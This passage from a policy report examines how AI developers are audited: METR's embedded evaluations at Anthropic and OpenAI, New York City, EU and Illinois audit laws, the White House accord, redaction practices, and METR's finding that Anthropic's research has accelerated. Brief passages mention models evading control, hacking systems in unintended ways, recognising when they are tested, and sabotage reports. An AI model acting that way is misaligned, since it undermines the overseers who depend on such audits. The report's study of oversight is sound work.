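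The dismissals matter to METR whichever account is correct. METR lost its technical contact, and other employees saw that someone in that role could lose his job and believe it was for talking to METR. The three wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. OpenAI's denial may not reassure employees who don't know which rule the three broke. If employees become more guarded, METR will find less, however independent it is. In the hospital example, suppose the auditor's chance of finding a serious defect falls from 60 to 40 percent because employees say less. Even if the auditor still discloses 90 percent of its findings, the hospital's estimate of the chance of a serious defect after a clean report rises from 10 to about 14 percent.

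The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which became one of the four assessors in November and can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. The fear about access is harder to rule out, because the access was narrower than Altman had promised in September. But nobody has shown that the dismissals were the cause, and OpenAI may have found the promise too difficult to carry out.

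OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, including from well-meaning employees. It could do so with less harm to outside audits by giving each contact person written rules on what they may share, and by having someone outside the company review any dismissal involving communication with an auditor.

### Can a company pay its own auditor?

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), the business scholar Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued that auditors can't stay impartial while they are deeply involved in a client's interests. On this view, most biased auditors sincerely believe their conclusions. They want to agree with the client, so they accept weak evidence for agreeing and demand strong evidence for objecting. In a later experiment, Bazerman and colleagues asked professional auditors to judge the same accounts. Those who imagined that the company had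 hired them were about 30 percent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. If the bias is unconscious, independence requires removing the auditor's ties to the client, because fines and codes of conduct won't do much when people don't think the warnings apply to them.

One argument for letting auditees pay is that the practice is common. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and serious errors in US company accounts appear to be rare. Auditors also have reputations to protect, and Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat. They think reputation works better where a few large firms dominate, but add that recent US history shows it isn't enough without regulation. In AI, until someone sets up a pool, auditors who refuse all payment from developers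 must rely on donors, whose money may not cover several million dollars a year for each company.

The Gujarat experiment partly supports both sides. The same audit firms reported honestly at some plants and falsely at others in the same season, which looks much more like a response to incentives than sincere bias. So auditors may be easier to reform than Bazerman and colleagues feared. But the plants where they reported honestly had not chosen or paid them. The experiment shows that auditors can change when someone cuts those ties and checks their work, but not that checks would be enough if the ties remained.

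How much independence an audit requires also depends on the question. Unconscious bias is much more likely to affect an auditor's reading of ambiguous evidence than a number that someone else will measure again. AI audits involve both kinds of question. An auditor that Northmere pays could reliably establish from the logs whether Northmere tested the released model, provided that an inspector might look at the same logs and Northmere couldn't quietly replace the auditor. But whether the risk from the model is "low" depends on expert judgment, which an inspector can't check by repeating a measurement. For that question, someone other than Northmere should choose the auditor and set the fee.

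## Audits required by law and what the first ones showed

New York City, the European Union and Illinois have passed laws that require audits, and all three let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. New York City's law covers hiring software and the EU's covers large online platforms. Auditors have already reported under both. Illinois will require the first audits of frontier AI developers in 2028.

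### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The *impact ratio* for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 and keeps using the tool has complied with that law, though someone could still sue under other laws.

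In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's narrow interpretation, the tool's score must be the only criterion, outweigh every other criterion or override a person's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

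Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a ratio of 0.70 could also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool because a recruiter glanced at each application, and published nothing. Readers would then see only the good results, as they would if Northmere hired three auditors and published only the most favorable report.

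In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

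Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, especially if the employer hasn't posted the notice. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better handling of complaints will help, but employers will still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

### The EU's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits extend to the algorithms that choose what users see, though the law isn't mainly about AI. The European Commission names each company in a public decision, so anyone can find out which companies must be audited. A company can challenge the decision in court. The clothing retailer Zalando did so and lost in the EU's General Court in 2025.

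Each platform pays for an audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months related to the matters examined, can't work for it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The overall opinion is negative if any of the conclusions is negative.

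Many of the first reports, published in late 2024, had negative overall opinions, which is some evidence that auditors chosen by their clients do not always approve them. But readers have to check the individual conclusions to learn how serious the failures are, because a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails most of its duties. Even a platform with a 98 percent chance of passing on each of 80 duties has only about a 20 percent chance (0.98^80) of passing on all of them.

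Some duties are easy to check, such as letting users appeal when a platform removes a post. The most important ones are much vaguer. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The act doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable, so auditors relied heavily on definitions and benchmarks the platforms supplied. Critics complained that the audits tested whether a platform had a process for assessing risk, not whether the process reduced risk. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that providers of AI systems are gaining similar influence, because they, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

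Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution was understandable because the Commission might soon contradict them, but readers most needed an independent view on those duties.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025, after its own two-year investigation, it imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million against X over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The risk of a large fine gives platforms a reason to take an audit seriously, but the regulator still needs its own investigators.

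### External evaluation under the EU's AI code

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it follows these rules by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

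The code commits developers to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for each serious risk. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

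The first exception saves work on small updates, but it depends on the developer's own comparison, and errors in earlier tests can carry over. If Northmere's next model scores the same on the factual biology questions, the company might call it similarly safe even if it is much better at guiding a beginner. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. Regulators should therefore ask to see the offer as well as evidence that no one replied.

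The code requires an evaluation of the model, which is narrower than an audit of the company. An evaluator could measure Northmere's released model correctly without learning that the company had skipped its own retest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules.

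### Illinois

California and New York require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither state requires an audit of whether they comply, according to the law firm Cooley. Illinois will require one under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later.

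The act defines a *frontier model* as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit requirement applies to a developer of such a model if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Suppose Northmere trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, training takes about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit. With 40 trillion tokens, it would take 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the act would not cover the model. If Northmere used 45 trillion tokens and its revenue was $480 million, it would still have to report serious incidents but would not need an audit. A company with wealthy investors and few customers could therefore train a very capable model without being audited.

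These thresholds are much clearer than "substantially assist or replace", though outsiders can't easily measure how much computing power a company used. Starting in 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state agency every year. If an expected company doesn't file, the agency can ask why. New York City has no comparable list of employers that use hiring tools.

The auditor must determine whether the developer complied with the act and assess its internal controls for ensuring compliance. The act requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so the audit also covers the developer's own promises. The framework must explain how the developer handles *catastrophic risk*, the risk that its model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident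 must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover emotional dependence on a chatbot or bias in hiring.

Among other things, the framework must state the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company will apply, and how it will protect unreleased model weights. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, so an auditor who looked only at the public chatbot would miss part of what the act requires.

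Northmere's skipped retest would be a clear departure from its framework, and the auditor would have to explain it. The promise that senior leadership will review risks "as appropriate" would still be hard to test. Illinois specifies the subjects a framework must address, which prevents a company from promising almost nothing. But the company still chooses most of its thresholds within those subjects and can change them, as long as it publishes material changes with a justification within 30 days.

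Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. They must also be free of certain conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Following the auditing standards is difficult because they come mainly from financial auditing. They cover how to plan work and document evidence, but not how many tests are enough to conclude that a model can't help make a pathogen.

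In the audit report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The auditor must judge which failures are material, since compliance only has to be substantial. If that judgment is too generous, readers can still use the required explanations to see what went wrong and reach their own conclusion.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state agency and the attorney general. It must keep the report for as long as it has the model, plus five years. The act exempts some related information from the state's freedom-of-information law, so the public may depend heavily on the developer's redacted version.

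Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost at least about that much, so the first penalty alone would give a company little financial reason to pay for a good audit. Repeated penalties and bad publicity may be stronger incentives. The size of the fine also matters less if the attorney general reads the reports and acts on them, but New York City's experience suggests that this can't be assumed.

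The act prohibits companies from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. That could help auditors, who get much of their information from staff. But the act wouldn't necessarily protect an employee who told an auditor about a safety problem that didn't violate it.

The Illinois law does not require any frontier developer to undergo an audit before 2028, and it may be changed or overridden before then. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws.

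### Registering auditors in California and Virginia

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures passed in 2026 that regulate auditors. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for *independent verification organizations*, the bills' term for outside bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for both measures, so its account is sympathetic.

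Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

A register can show buyers who an auditor is and who owns the firm. A license means the state has allowed the firm to operate, usually after checking its qualifications. Accreditation means a specialist body has examined the firm's competence and continues to check it. If California only collected names and addresses, its register would do little to keep out bad auditors. It would be more useful if it also listed each auditor's past clients, why any engagement ended early, and whether the auditor had sold the client other services. That would help expose a company that replaced a critical auditor with a friendlier one, as Vale allegedly did.

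California also has to define an AI audit carefully. A definition limited to audits that a law requires would let academics and watchdog groups examine AI systems without registering. A broader definition might require researchers to register before they test a chatbot and publish the results, and a company they criticized could complain if they hadn't.

The California working groups have little existing work to draw on. The Transparency Coalition calls the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 risk management framework the only generally recognized one, and companies use it voluntarily. If the groups produce detailed standards before 2028, auditors in Illinois could use them as best practice.

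### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. xAI is now part of SpaceX. The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of its substance. Each company promises to:

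- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls;
- have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and oversee repairs.

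The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company presumably decides what is intended, so this criterion can be very weak. If Northmere designs a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests and it does, the auditor could confirm that the filter is operating as intended without considering whether half is enough. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness, but there the company must at least publish a framework that outsiders can criticize.

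The words "auditor or evaluator" also cover very different kinds of work. A firm that spent a week testing one model might qualify as an evaluator, and so might METR's team inside Anthropic. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigor. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but anyone can verify the omissions by reading the accord.

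Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations proposed some of the missing definitions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions bar a frontier AI company from owning or governing its evaluators, doing other significant business with them, or making their pay depend on the findings. Evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work. Companies must also bring in several organizations and let them explain where they disagree. The accord includes none of this detail. It also appears to let companies choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*.

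The original accord had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

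So a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will check. This could work well if the auditor can criticize the draft standards before they become final. But the company could also sign a fixed-scope contract before anyone knows what the audit should cover, so contracts should let the auditor extend the work once the standards exist.

Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, so they may have to do little new to meet the December deadline. The deadline could matter more for xAI and Nvidia, which METR did not name as participants in its four-company pilot.

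Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the administration has announced no way to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, which might include a company that advertised a safety audit it had never commissioned. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, had given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation doesn't show that anyone received favorable treatment, but it is a reason to want enforcement that doesn't depend on the White House.

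Supporters of the accord can fairly answer that it will put an outside auditor in each company a year before Illinois requires one. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins, and the accord gives six of them a chance to do one. But a trial audit with a narrow scope and a private report could also become the industry norm.

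### The rules compared

| Rule | Status | Who decides whether it applies | What the examiner checks | What the public sees | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | The employer | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | A summary | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | First reports in late 2024 | The Commission, based on user numbers | The act's duties, some of them vague | A report, with redactions | Up to 6% of turnover |
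| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | Developers sign voluntarily and judge whether an exception applies | Serious risks from the model | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | The law, using computing and revenue thresholds | The act's duties, including the company's own framework | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
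| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed in 2026 | Depends on the definition of an AI audit | Standards that working groups will develop | A register of auditors | A ban on unregistered auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study under way | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Companies volunteer | Whether controls work "as intended" | No publication required | None announced |

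The Digital Services Act has the best provisions on penalties and on which companies are covered. Illinois has the most suitable audit for frontier developers because it covers internal controls and unreleased models. A stronger law would combine these features, with a regulator naming the companies covered, an auditor examining their internal practices, and fines that grow with their revenue. It would still need better criteria than any of these laws has, and someone other than the company would need to choose the auditor.

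### Who is qualified to audit?

Illinois expects an auditor to understand both auditing and the safety of frontier models, and few people know both. Desai says that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while professional auditors know how to examine internal controls and evidence. An accountant might find Northmere's missing signature but never question its biology test, and a machine-learning researcher might do the reverse. A team with both kinds of expertise is the obvious solution, provided it reports who examined what.

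The most developed system for checking AI auditors comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An outside certifier checks the organization against them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, such as the knowledge their auditors need. A national accreditation body checks that certifiers meet those requirements, so buyers don't have to rely on a certifier's own claims about its competence.

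However, these standards cover management. An accredited certifier can confirm that Northmere has a procedure for assessing biological risk, has assigned someone to run it and reviews it every year. The certifier doesn't have to check whether the 200 questions measure the right ability. Schellman issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Anthropic in January 2025. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered different matters, such as whether models recognize when they are being tested, so neither kind of examination can replace the other.

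Some newer services try to combine the two. Desai describes one, offered jointly by the American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that helps fund AVERI. It pairs *SOC 2*, an established type of accountants' report on a company's data controls, with certification of AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Frequent retesting makes sense for products that change every few weeks. But the service covers AI agents that businesses buy, and a frontier developer's unreleased models would need a much broader examination.

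A shortage of qualified people may limit audits more than a shortage of money. METR's team inside Anthropic has six members, and Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI. With teams of that size, the accord's six signatories would need 36 people by the end of December, and the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored would need 72. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would further shrink the pool of candidates.

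Money is less scarce. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, which fits Brundage and colleagues' estimate of "several million", $400 million would pay for 80 audits. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so most of the money will have to go into training people and developing methods.

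This partnership also shows how scarcity can weaken independence. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging finding about Claude could hurt that business. Accenture would probably have too much other business with Anthropic to evaluate it under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. Yet Accenture can hire and train large teams, and its experience with corporate customers may help it find problems that a research nonprofit would miss. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by giving Accenture's work to teams that don't sell or deploy Claude, and by having METR or another evaluator check the most important conclusions.

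Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Regulators can't accredit evaluators against standards until those standards are written. For the next few years, accreditation can test general skills, such as handling evidence and managing conflicts of interest. Auditing games, in which auditors look for planted flaws, could test technical ability. A firm that misses most of the flaws shouldn't audit a frontier developer, even if it has long experience auditing other companies.

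### Do required audits give false comfort?

A bad audit may be worse than none if people trust it. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Trehu warn that inadequate audits can falsely reassure people and hide the problems they were supposed to expose. A legal requirement could make this worse, because readers may assume the state endorses the result. Companies also have a reason to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law.

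Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies again have a serious defect, and a weak audit required by law reports only 40 of them. A company with a clean report has about a 17 percent chance of a serious defect (160 ÷ 960). But a hospital that thinks the audit catches 80 percent of defects would estimate the chance at about 5 percent (40 ÷ 840).

If the hospital buys only when it thinks the chance is below 10 percent, it would have bought nothing without the audit, because its estimate was 20 percent. The audit has made the hospital less safe, because it now buys from companies that are more than three times as risky as it believes. But if the hospital would have bought an AI system anyway, the audit helps a little, because it can avoid the 40 companies with bad reports.

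The strength of the objection that weak audits give false comfort depends partly on what people would do without an audit. Most customers already buy AI systems that no outsider has audited, and other people are exposed to AI systems they didn't choose. Even a weak audit can be an improvement for both groups. Developers' own reports can also give false comfort. California and New York require companies to publish frameworks but don't require an audit of compliance, and a reader can mistake a detailed framework for evidence that the company follows it.

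The evidence from the first required audits is mixed. Auditors issued negative opinions on large platforms, which shows that a required audit can be unfavorable. In New York City, the law required employers to publish their audits, and so few did that outsiders could see something had gone wrong. Gujarat's required audits were still unreliable more than a decade after they began, so a requirement can preserve a bad system if nobody checks the auditors.

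A required audit may also help a company defend itself in court, since the company can cite a favorable report as proof that it took care. But the law firm Cooley warns its clients that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that the findings may become evidence in lawsuits, and it advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit process. This is ordinary legal advice, but it could lead companies to route sensitive findings through their lawyers and withhold them. Legislators could prevent some of this by specifying which facts a company can't redact, including the scope of the audit, any records the company refused to provide, and every failure to follow its own framework.

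In Illinois, the phrase "substantially complied" is the most likely to reassure readers falsely. A hospital may read it as "safe", when it could mean that the company followed most of a framework it wrote itself. The auditor should state the scope of the work and the level of assurance next to that phrase.

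## From finding to repair

If Northmere's auditor had written only that "testing should be improved", Northmere could have added ten questions to its biology test and considered the matter closed. It could still have released an untested model next.

### How to write a finding

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes *Government Auditing Standards*, usually called the Yellow Book. Under these standards, a finding has four elements. The *condition* is what the auditor found, and the *criterion* is what should have happened. The *cause* is the reason for the difference, and the *effect* is the harm the difference did or could do. The auditor then makes a *recommendation* that addresses the cause.

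"Testing should be improved" is a recommendation without any of the other elements. The full finding might look like this:

| Part | Northmere's skipped retest |
|---|---|
| Condition | Northmere tested its model on March 3, trained it for two more weeks and released it on March 20 without testing it again |
| Criterion | The framework promises a biological-weapons test before each release, and added safeguards if the score exceeds 40 percent |
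| Cause | The release system accepts a form with one signature, and nobody compares the version on the form with the version tested |
| Effect | The released model scores 44 percent, and customers are using it without the promised safeguards |
| Recommendation | Add the safeguards or withdraw the model, and make it impossible to release an untested version |
| Severity | Critical |
| Owner | The head of safety |
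| Deadline | 7 days for the safeguards, 45 days for the release system |
| Closing test | The auditor tests the new safeguards, then submits an untested dummy model, which the release system must reject |

The cause is the easiest part to get wrong. An engineer told the auditor that the head of safety had been on leave. If the auditor had accepted this as the cause, she might have recommended avoiding releases during holidays. But the product director had also signed alone at the two previous releases, so the cause was that the system allowed a release with only one signature.

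The last four rows go beyond the elements in the Yellow Book, though the book advises auditors to make specific, measurable recommendations and address them to people with the authority to act. If Northmere's head of safety can't stop a release, the owner should be someone who can. The product director can, but probably also has a launch date to meet.

Auditors also need to define severity. METR's grades of minor, significant and critical measure how much an issue affects a risk report's conclusion, not how urgently it needs fixing. METR classed Anthropic's miscounted survey answer as significant, but correcting it would take a minute and wouldn't make anyone safer. Northmere's auditor should grade the skipped retest by how much harm it could cause and how soon.

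The dummy model is a better closing test than waiting for three releases with complete paperwork, because it tests the repair directly. If staff still skipped the retest half the time, three releases in a row would have complete paperwork by chance one time in eight. The auditor should leave the design of the new release system to Northmere, because otherwise she would be checking her own work the following year.

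### Who controls the published text

A company with a veto over an audit report can stop its publication, and readers may never learn that the report existed. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review of the company's misalignment estimate. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but the reviewers knew about it while they were writing.

The power to edit is less drastic but harder for readers to notice. For a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed the arrangement, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any.

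A right of *factual correction* lets the company point out mistakes, but the auditor decides what to change. METR did something similar with its *Frontier Risk Report*. It sent the draft to the four companies a week before the planned publication date and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

A right of redaction lets the company remove particular facts, which does less damage if the auditor can tell readers about it. METR explained in its November review that, under a policy it published on October 14, 2026, it can disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. The Yellow Book similarly requires government auditors to say when they have omitted confidential or sensitive information, and why.

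Suppose Northmere removes the 44 percent score from its audit report. Readers would still see that the company hadn't retested the model, but many would assume the score had stayed near 31 percent. If the auditor could add "Northmere removed the released model's score, and our severity rating depends on it", a hospital would know to ask for the number before buying.

A notice like this works best for a few important redactions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't mention every removal. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Each of these decisions may have been reasonable, but many small cuts can change the impression a report gives even if no single cut is important enough to mention.

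### Four tests of a redaction

METR also judges the redactions that developers make in their own risk reports. It asks four questions:

- *Scope:* What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- *Justification:* Does METR agree with the reasons the company gave publicly?
- *Balance:* Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
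- *Materiality:* Does any redaction matter to METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR applied these tests to five redacted passages. Anthropic had labeled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted passages did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

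These tests cover only text that a company writes and then redacts. Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company could therefore do well on all four tests by leaving evidence out of its report from the start. An auditor can prevent this by listing every piece of evidence behind the conclusion and marking which ones the public can see.

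### METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

The hardest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

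Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is METR's estimate that a score combining many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

The confidence interval for that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about task difficulty, gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors.

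METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it by October 2026, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they tested many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

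Researchers working twelve times faster may be consistent with overall progress being only twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress depends on training compute and better methods, and finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If training compute grows at its old rate, doubling overall progress might require methods to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers would then have to work about four to nine times as fast, since 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. Cotra suggests that the figure today may be closer to ten, because good ideas get harder to find. The poll could therefore be right, but this doesn't make it strong evidence.

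Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

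Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which METR recorded without endorsing, is plausible. A competitor could learn from a measurement that shows which methods are working best, and METR's report would then speed up the development it was meant to help people oversee. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything informative about AI research, so someone outside the company needs to judge each redaction.

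### What readers can still rely on

Readers can have some confidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, because METR published its benchmark analysis and all the alternative estimates it reported were above 1. The evidence that the rate roughly doubled is weaker. Some of those estimates were much lower than 2, and METR prefers "about twice" partly because of evidence that the public can't see.

The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration requires even more trust in METR. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for the claim were among the redactions. Those reasons matter because Anthropic's threshold requires both that the pace of progress has doubled compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research. In a filing for its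 planned stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Readers of the public report can check only part of the evidence for the first condition and even less for the second.

Readers have a few reasons to trust METR here. It kept control over its methods and conclusions, and it told readers that the redactions made them rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result didn't simply confirm its expectations. METR also disclosed that one team member had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

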